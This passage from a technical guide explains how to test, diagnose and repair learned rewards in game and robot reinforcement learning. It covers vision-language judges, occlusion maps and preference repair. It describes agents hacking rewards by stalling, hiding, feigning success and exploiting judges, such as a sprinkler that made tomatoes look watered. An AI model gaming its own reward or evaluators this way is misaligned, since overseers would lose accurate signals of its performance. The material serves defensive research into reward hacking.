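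The researchers' own method, FOUNDER, turns a task description into a goal state inside a learned simulation and rewards the agent for being few steps away from that state. WM-CLIP rewards similarity between the agent's state and the description. A third version keeps FOUNDER's goal state but rewards similarity to it instead of the number of steps being small. The researchers measured precision and recall on seven simulated movement tasks, using the true reward to decide which recordings were good. The task score covers 19 movement and kitchen tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 1.

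| Reward | Precision | Recall | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOUNDER | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| FOUNDER with resemblance | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

FOUNDER missed more than half of the good recordings and still trained the best agents. Wang and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than recall here. The comparison doesn't isolate precision, though, because FOUNDER's reward also correlated better with the true reward (0.54, against 0.40 for WM-CLIP).

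The same study has the closest examples of stalling and pretended play. An agent told to run could stand still when it was rewarded for resembling the goal state. With that reward, the simulated cheetah and walker scored above 0.9 at standing but only 0.21 at running. Another method, GenRL, matches the agent's appearance to the task step by step. With GenRL, a robot waved its arm near a light switch without turning it on, and the success rate on that task was zero.

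### Stricter thresholds and better prompts

In *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a robot learned partly from generated videos of its own attempts, and a small version of Qwen3-VL selected the ones it judged successful. The researchers tested the model on 40 recordings they had labelled by hand. When asked for a plain yes or no, it approved 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures. About a third of the approved recordings (8 of 23) were failures, and generating more videos would not have lowered that share. One way to reduce false approvals is to require more confidence from the model before it approves a recording.

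Guo and colleagues then used the probability the model gave the word "yes" and accepted only recordings that scored above 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced false approvals. After two rounds of training, the average success rate on five tasks was 86.8%, compared with 75.2% when the robot learned only from its real successes. They did not train a robot without the threshold, so it is unknown how much the threshold contributed to that gain.

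A threshold removes only the mistakes the model is unsure about. The closed drawer got the highest possible score, so no stricter cutoff would have rejected it.

Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If only 5 of 100 recordings were successes and the error rates stayed the same, the plain yes-or-no judge would approve about 3 of the successes and 42 of the 95 failures. Its precision would fall from 65% to about 7%. Precision measured on skilled play is therefore a poor guide to precision at the start of training, when successes are rare.

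Demonstrations offer another remedy. The method of Gumbsch and colleagues, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction and leaves the model itself unchanged:

1. Cut each demonstration off at every moment, and label each clip by whether the task is complete at its end. Three demonstrations were enough in simulation, and the real robot used ten.
2. Give a second vision-language model the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five misjudged clips, and ask for a better instruction.
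3. Keep the new instruction if it scores higher, and repeat 100 times.

The score is

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips approved

Cutting false approvals by one percentage point adds as much to the score as raising true approvals from 0 to 100%. A judge that rejects everything scores 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.01, so a search can get stuck there. The researchers ran ten searches per task and kept the best instruction.

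| Simulated task | Unfinished clips approved, before and after | Finished clips approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1%, 0% | 100%, 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3%, 0% | 0.6%, 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0%, 0% | 0%, 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4%, 0% | 33.3%, 6.7% |

These rates come from the demonstrations used to choose the instruction, so they may be better than the rates on new recordings would be. The training results are stronger evidence. Even in the square-nut task, where the judge approved only one finished clip in 15 under the new instruction, training with it produced a better agent than training with the original. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, success was 20 percentage points higher after about 100 episodes.

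The rewritten instruction can still describe the wrong task. One instruction for closing a box required the robot to lift the box off the table, which was not part of the task. A tester should read the instruction as well as checking its score.

All the rejected clips in Demo2Reward are unfinished parts of good attempts. In a game, the equivalent would be a skilled player who hasn't scored yet, which is very different from a player who hides for ten minutes. The set of clips to reject should therefore include hiding, fleeing and deliberate missing. Training a judge on more failures can make it more accurate. Lee and colleagues' smaller model had an average error of 1.45 points when most of its data showed successes, and 0.85 after they added failures made from the same videos by cutting some short and pairing others with an instruction that the robot had not carried out.

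### What carries over to games

The evidence from games is thin. Wang and colleagues tested FOUNDER on five Minecraft tasks: hunting a cow, hunting a sheep, shearing a sheep, milking a cow and chopping trees. It did better than GenRL on three and about as well on two. It matched or beat MineCLIP, a reward model trained on Minecraft material from the internet, on three of the five. Wang and colleagues reported only success rates for Minecraft and did not test how any of the rewards rated hiding, stalling or pretended play.

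MineCLIP's reward formula is a reason to run that test, because it can favour long episodes, as can any reward that never falls below zero. The formula takes the estimated probability that a video matches the task description, subtracts the probability of guessing the match at random, and sets negative results to zero.

Gumbsch and colleagues describe SENSEI, an earlier system that rewards an agent according to a vision-language model's preferences between images. One version relied on detailed explanations of a game's graphics. SENSEI was designed for exploration without a set task, so its results don't show whether such a judge ranks scoring above avoidance.

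Robotics studies suggest that agents can learn to exploit a judge that approves convincing failures. This should also apply to games, because it depends on how agents learn, not what they control. The error rates, however, should not carry over. RoboReward 8B, the best of the 22 models on real robot videos, failed to train useful agents in the simulated tasks of Gumbsch and colleagues, who suspect that its training on real robots didn't transfer. A video generator can also cheat in ways that a player can't, for instance by making a wall disappear. The judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may make fewer mistakes.

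The result of a robot task is often visible in the last frame, but in a game such as Beam Rider, a hit may begin and end between two of the five frames that the judge receives. Giving the judge more frames may not help, since the full video gave worse training results than five frames in two of the simulated robot tasks. Another difficulty with games is that a vision-language model may be able to read the score on the screen.

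### A short test

1. Record about 30 episodes each of skilled play, partly skilled play, hiding, doing nothing and deliberate missing. Cover the score and any other counter that reveals it.
2. Fix the model, the question and the number of frames. Judge every recording both as a whole episode and over an equal number of steps. If the model compares pairs, show each pair in both orders and count a changed answer as an error.
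3. Report the approval rate or average rating for each behaviour separately. The judge fails if any kind of avoidance does as well as partly skilled play. Even with no approvals in 30 recordings of hiding, the true rate could be as high as 10%.
4. Keep the recordings and change the question from "Did the player shoot any aliens?" to "Did the player avoid being hit?" The answers for hiding should change from no to yes. If they don't, the model may be reacting to the general look of the game.
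5. Choose a threshold on half of the recordings and check it on the other half. Prefer one that rejects all avoidance, as long as it still approves enough good play for an agent to learn from.
6. Train a new agent on the judge's answers, and watch the recordings that combine a high rating with a low true score. Add them to the test set and repeat from step 2.

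## Finding the cause of a wrong ranking and repairing it

A wrong ranking shows that a learned reward has a fault but doesn't identify it. If hiding ranks above shooting, the network may be adding a small bonus at every step, reacting to the shelter, or failing to detect when a shot lands. These faults need different repairs, so a tester should look for the cause before collecting more data.

### Blurring and editing the screen

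*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* describes a way to find out what a reward model reacts to. The researchers blurred one small region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the learned reward changed. This produces an occlusion map, which highlights the regions that affect the reward most. They used these maps to find that the Seaquest reward relied on the score display and the Breakout reward on the ball.

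The researchers then removed the score display. The Breakout reward still rose at the right moments, but the Seaquest reward became much noisier. Seaquest shows the new score in the image that the reward model has to rate, but Breakout shows it one step later, too late to help. Bad labels can't explain the fault in Seaquest, because the researchers fitted these rewards directly to the game's score.

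In a small grid world, they used edited images to confirm a more surprising guess. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, which appeared in one of two corners and disappeared from view when the agent stood on it. The learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after each move, although only the image before the move shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the network gave a point whenever it saw no goal. They tested this by drawing situations that never occur in the task:

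- With no goal anywhere, the reward was close to 1 instead of 0.
- With two goals and the agent standing on one, it was close to 0 instead of 1.
- With many goals, it was negative.

An agent that found a way to remove the goal could therefore have earned this reward without reaching it.

A tester can apply the same method to a misranked recording:

1. Find the stretch that earned the most learned reward.
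2. Blur small regions of those images one at a time, and note which ones change the reward.
3. Make a specific guess, such as "the reward is higher when the cannon is under a shelter".
4. Edit the images so that only the suspected feature changes, and score them again.
5. Make the same edit in every test recording, and see whether the ranking changes.

The last step matters because a large change in the reward may not affect what an agent learns. The researchers trained agents with and without the score display, using rewards they had fitted with the display visible.

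| Game | Score display | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |

The Seaquest reward lost its main source of information but still trained an agent to more than half the control's score. The Breakout reward hardly changed, yet its agent reached only about a third of the control's score. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the controls also scored less without the display even though their reward was unaffected. An occlusion map doesn't predict how well an agent will play.

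It also can't reveal a constant bonus per step, because that bonus doesn't depend on any part of the screen.

### Comparing two continuations from the same moment

Another way to diagnose a reward is to play two different ways from the same position and compare the rewards. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, automated the search for informative pairs of this kind. Their program takes a stretch of an agent's play and searches for an alternative that begins in the same situation. It gives priority to pairs that are short and similar, earn very different rewards, and don't repeat earlier examples.

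Wehner and colleagues tested this on one learned reward in a grid world, where the player rescues people from a burning building. To measure how much the pairs revealed, they trained a second neural network on 800 of them and had it predict the reward of unseen stretches. Its predictions correlated at most 0.60 with the real rewards, explaining at most 36% of the variation. Pairs made by random play were much less informative. The best search took about 15 seconds per pair. They didn't test whether the pairs help people, who may learn from them differently.

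The idea suits pretended play well. Atari emulators can save and reload a position, so a tester could save Space Invaders just before a shot and continue from there twice, once with the shot hitting an alien and once with it passing between two. If both continuations earn the same reward, the network isn't responding to the hit. However, the method compares average rewards per step, so it can't detect survival bias.

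### Rewards that people can read

A tester could find the cause of a wrong ranking more easily if the reward were readable from the start. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) learned rewards from comparisons as decision trees and used them to look for misaligned incentives. A decision tree applies a series of simple tests and assigns a reward at the end of each path. For Space Invaders, it might test whether an alien was just destroyed and, if not, whether the cannon is under a shelter. If the path "no alien destroyed, under a shelter" ends in +0.1, the tester can see why hiding ranks too high.

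*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) applies reward trees to flying and describes them as a compromise between linear formulas, which can express little, and neural networks, which people can't read. The questions in a tree need meaningful quantities, such as the distance to a laser, so someone would first have to extract these from the Atari screen. Wehner and colleagues also warn that readable rewards can perform worse.

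A tester could instead fit a tree to imitate an existing network. But *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* cautions that the simpler copy may not reproduce the faults the tester is trying to find.

### Adding the overrated behaviour to the data

The easiest repair is to record the overrated behaviour, rank it low and fit the reward again. For Seaquest, Brown and colleagues added one 3,000-step no-op recording, ranked it below the 12 demonstrations and sampled the posterior again.

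| Policy | True score | Mean before | Mean after | Lower bound before | Lower bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 338.6 | 24.3 | 0.5 | 10.8 | −0.5 |
| Checkpoint B | 827.2 | 53.6 | 3.7 | 24.1 | 2.0 |
| Checkpoint C | 872.2 | 56.0 | 3.8 | 25.4 | 2.1 |
| Checkpoint D | 887.6 | 55.8 | 3.2 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| No-op | 0.0 | 2,471.6 | −321.7 | 842.5 | −578.2 |

The recording was longer than the checkpoints' average episodes, so it supplied the long bad episode that the demonstrations lacked. Under the new reward, doing nothing went from earning about 0.025 per step to losing about 0.003. The checkpoints still earned slightly more than zero per step, so the new reward didn't penalise every long episode.

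The repair made one part of the ranking slightly worse. Before the repair, the reward misordered one pair of checkpoints, C and D. Afterwards, it ranked D below both B and C. The true scores of these three are close, so this may not matter much, but it is a reason to repeat the whole ranking test after a repair.

In Breakout, the reward overrated the no-op policy, which does nothing, and the lower bound gave a false alarm about the best agent, so the repair needed two recordings. Brown and colleagues ranked a recording of the best agent above all the demonstrations and a recording of the no-op policy below them. The best agent's mean rose from 98.2 to 606.8 and its lower bound from −370.2 to 289.1. The no-op policy's mean fell from 41.2 to −5.0 and its lower bound from 1.0 to −13.5. Both measures then ranked all six policies correctly.

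In both games, sampling again changed only the weights on the network's 64 features, so the features must already have distinguished idling from play. If adding a recording doesn't correct the ranking, the features may not capture the relevant difference, and the tester will have to retrain the whole network.

These results don't show that the repair works for other kinds of avoidance, because the researchers tested the same policies whose recordings they had just added. A reward model could learn to rate a motionless submarine low and still overrate one that swims back and forth in safe water. A tester can check for this by adding a no-op recording, keeping hiding and fleeing out of the data, and seeing whether those two behaviours also fall in rank. Repeating the test with a different behaviour held out each time would show how far the repair generalises.

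The added recordings should also vary in length and include both short failures and long successful episodes. If every bad example is long, the network may learn that length itself is bad, and an agent may then try to end the game quickly. Bayesian REX doesn't need a complete ranking, so a tester can leave out comparisons between two behaviours that both score zero.

### Collecting comparisons while the agent trains

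A tester can only add behaviours that somebody has already found. If people keep comparing clips during training, the agent finds new ones itself. Once it starts to exploit a fault in the reward model, clips of the exploit appear among those that people judge, and their answers lower the reward for that behaviour.

In their 2018 Atari study, Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When people kept giving feedback during training, the drops in score were temporary, and the researchers concluded that this continued feedback was effective in preventing reward hacking.

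The protection depends on how soon people see the new behaviour. The researchers chose clips at random and asked for fewer comparisons as training went on. Their formula implies roughly 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps at the start and about 5 at the end, so people check an exploit less often if it appears late in training. Contractors labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent could take 1.2 million steps between sessions. At the study's rate of 750 labels an hour, one person would need about nine hours to label all 6,800 comparisons.

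Choosing some clips because their learned reward is unusually high might catch exploits sooner. Ibarz and colleagues didn't test this. They considered choosing clips by the reward model's uncertainty, but the earlier version of that method had not improved on random choice.

Continuing feedback has two further limits. First, it corrects only what labellers recognise as a mistake. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors judged clips throughout training, but they punished deaths and produced a passive agent. Second, it does more to keep the agent being trained from exploiting the reward than to repair the reward itself. The frozen rewards that new agents exploited all came from runs with continuing feedback. Anyone who wants to reuse the final reward still has to train new agents on it, have people compare their play, and repeat this until new agents stop finding exploits.

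### Correcting a hand-written reward

Sometimes a designer can write down most of the reward but overlooks a way to exploit it. Preference-Based Reward Repair, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the hand-written formula and learns only a correction:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + correction

In each round, people compare the newly trained agent with a reference policy, which can be a simple or mediocre player. A neural network then learns the correction from all the comparisons so far. Any exploit the agent has found should be obvious when compared with ordinary play.

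Suppose the hand-written reward for Space Invaders gives 1 point per alien and 0.05 per step. A shooter that destroys 10 aliens in 600 steps gets 40, and a hider that survives for 938 steps gets 46.9. A person prefers the shooter. The correction could fix the ranking by raising the shooter's return or by lowering the hider's. Raising the shooter's return could also reward its mistakes, so the method favours lowering the hider's. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

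- the usual Bradley-Terry penalty for predicting people's choices badly
- λ₁ × the average squared correction to both episodes, for pairs that the hand-written reward ranked correctly
- λ₂ × the average squared correction to the preferred episode, for pairs that it ranked wrongly

The shooter is the preferred episode in a misranked pair, so changing its return adds to the third penalty, while changing the hider's return doesn't. A correction of −10 lowers the hider's return to 36.9 and raises the predicted chance that a person prefers the shooter from 0.1% to 96%. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over the rounds, so the method can eventually make other changes if the comparisons require them.

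Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with known faults.

| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns when infections were low |
| Insulin dosing | Put the cost of treatment first | Sacrificed the patient's health to save money |
| Traffic control | Rewarded average speed | Blocked the on-ramp so that other cars couldn't merge |
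| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counted tomatoes that only looked watered | Went to a sprinkler that made them look watered |

The tomato task is the closest to pretended play, because the agent gets credit for the appearance of success.

The repaired rewards trained agents that beat the reference policy in all four tasks. After two rounds of repair, the method was well ahead of every alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in traffic control. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction with only the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. In every task except traffic control, the method had a statistically significant lead over each alternative in at least one round. No alternative significantly beat it after the first round. The results are averages over three training runs.

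Without the two extra penalties, the method's results were worse and less stable in all four tasks, and the repaired reward overrated the reference policy's poor actions. The choice of comparisons also mattered, since other methods with the same penalties matched the original's efficiency only in traffic control. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, as the method did at least as well as the alternatives even with one that started from random settings.

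The main weakness of the evidence is that a program made all the comparisons, using the true reward over whole episodes. People would find it much harder to compare two insulin records covering 5,760 steps each. The paper proves that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, but only for a linear reward and a version of the method with extra exploration, which the experiments didn't use.

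This study did not include an Atari game or start from a learned reward. A learned reward could replace the hand-written one in the formula, and comparing whole episodes would give evidence about the per-step constant. But adding the extra penalties assumes that the original reward is mostly right, which a tester would have to check first.

### Asking for reasons as well as choices

A labeller's choice between two clips doesn't show the reason for it. The labeller may prefer a clip because the player hit an alien or because the player survived, and the network has to infer which. In two studies from 2026, researchers also asked for the reason.

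In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used a car racing game in which driving on new track earns points and driving on grass loses them. They first asked whether each clip was safe. If only one clip was safe, it was automatically preferred, with a target probability of 1. If both were safe, the labeller chose between them, and the chosen clip got a target of 0.75.

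Under the Bradley-Terry model, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1, between the two clips' total rewards. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the total rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart, which makes safety count for more than speed.

Giving reasons added little time. An answer with a reason took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.1 to 7.4 for a choice alone, and 500 answers took about 66 minutes. The resulting agent spent significantly less time on the grass than agents trained on choices alone, but it scored less. The method still worked when many answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong, but it failed when more than about 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. Harder versions of the game, with potholes and other cars, needed 1,000 to 1,500 answers.

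For a game like Space Invaders, this exact scheme could make hiding worse. A clip in which the cannon hides is safe, so it would automatically beat one in which the cannon hits three aliens and then dies. A tester who wants to correct avoidance should give scoring the stronger target instead. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that changing the targets shifted the car's priorities, for example between avoiding grass and avoiding potholes. But the car can score while staying on the road, and a cannon can't score while hiding, so the racing results don't show how well the reversed scheme would work in a game like Space Invaders.

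In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot. Labellers tagged each choice with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and the reward network learned to predict both the choice and the tags. The researchers also tried regularisation, which penalises rewards that are large or change abruptly. They added the learned reward to the task's own reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three people then compared the robots' paths without knowing which method had produced them.

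| Training | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Blind rating, weight 0.1 | Blind rating, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| With regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped, but regularisation alone usually did as well or better and required nothing extra from the labellers, so it is worth trying first. When game episodes differ in length, it needs the same care as normalisation, because penalising large rewards also tends to pull the average reward towards zero, which affects the constant per step.

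The reasons labellers give may be more useful for diagnosis. If labellers mark "avoided being hit" far more often than "hit an alien", a tester can see the likely source of a bias towards hiding before fitting any reward model.

### Matching symptoms to repairs

Different faults can produce the same symptom, so the check should come before the repair.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check | Repair |
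|---|---|---|---|
| Idling ranks high over whole episodes but low at equal length | A positive reward at every step | Subtract small constants and rank again | Fix the zero point, or add a long idle recording with a low rank |
| Hiding ranks high even at equal length | Too few clips of scoring, or labellers who mainly punish deaths | Count scoring events in the clips, and compare the labels with the score | Add comparisons between scoring and hiding, and rewrite the instructions |
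| Deliberate missing ranks as high as hitting | The network doesn't register hits | Compare a hit and a miss from the same saved position | Add such pairs, and retrain the whole network if that fails |
| The ranking changes when part of the display is covered | The network relies on the score or a counter | Change only that part of the image | Hide it and fit the reward again |
| A behaviour has a high mean but a low bound | The data don't establish its value | Watch the recording | Rank it high or low, and sample again |
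| The agent repeats the steps before a reward without earning it | The network rewards those steps too early | Compare learned and true rewards over short stretches | Add pairs that differ only in whether the final step succeeds |
| The learned return rises in training while the score falls | The agent has found an overrated behaviour | Watch the clips with the highest learned reward | Compare them with ordinary play, then train new agents |
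| Both returns stay low in training | The agent may have failed to learn | Train another agent on the true reward | Change the training method before changing the reward |
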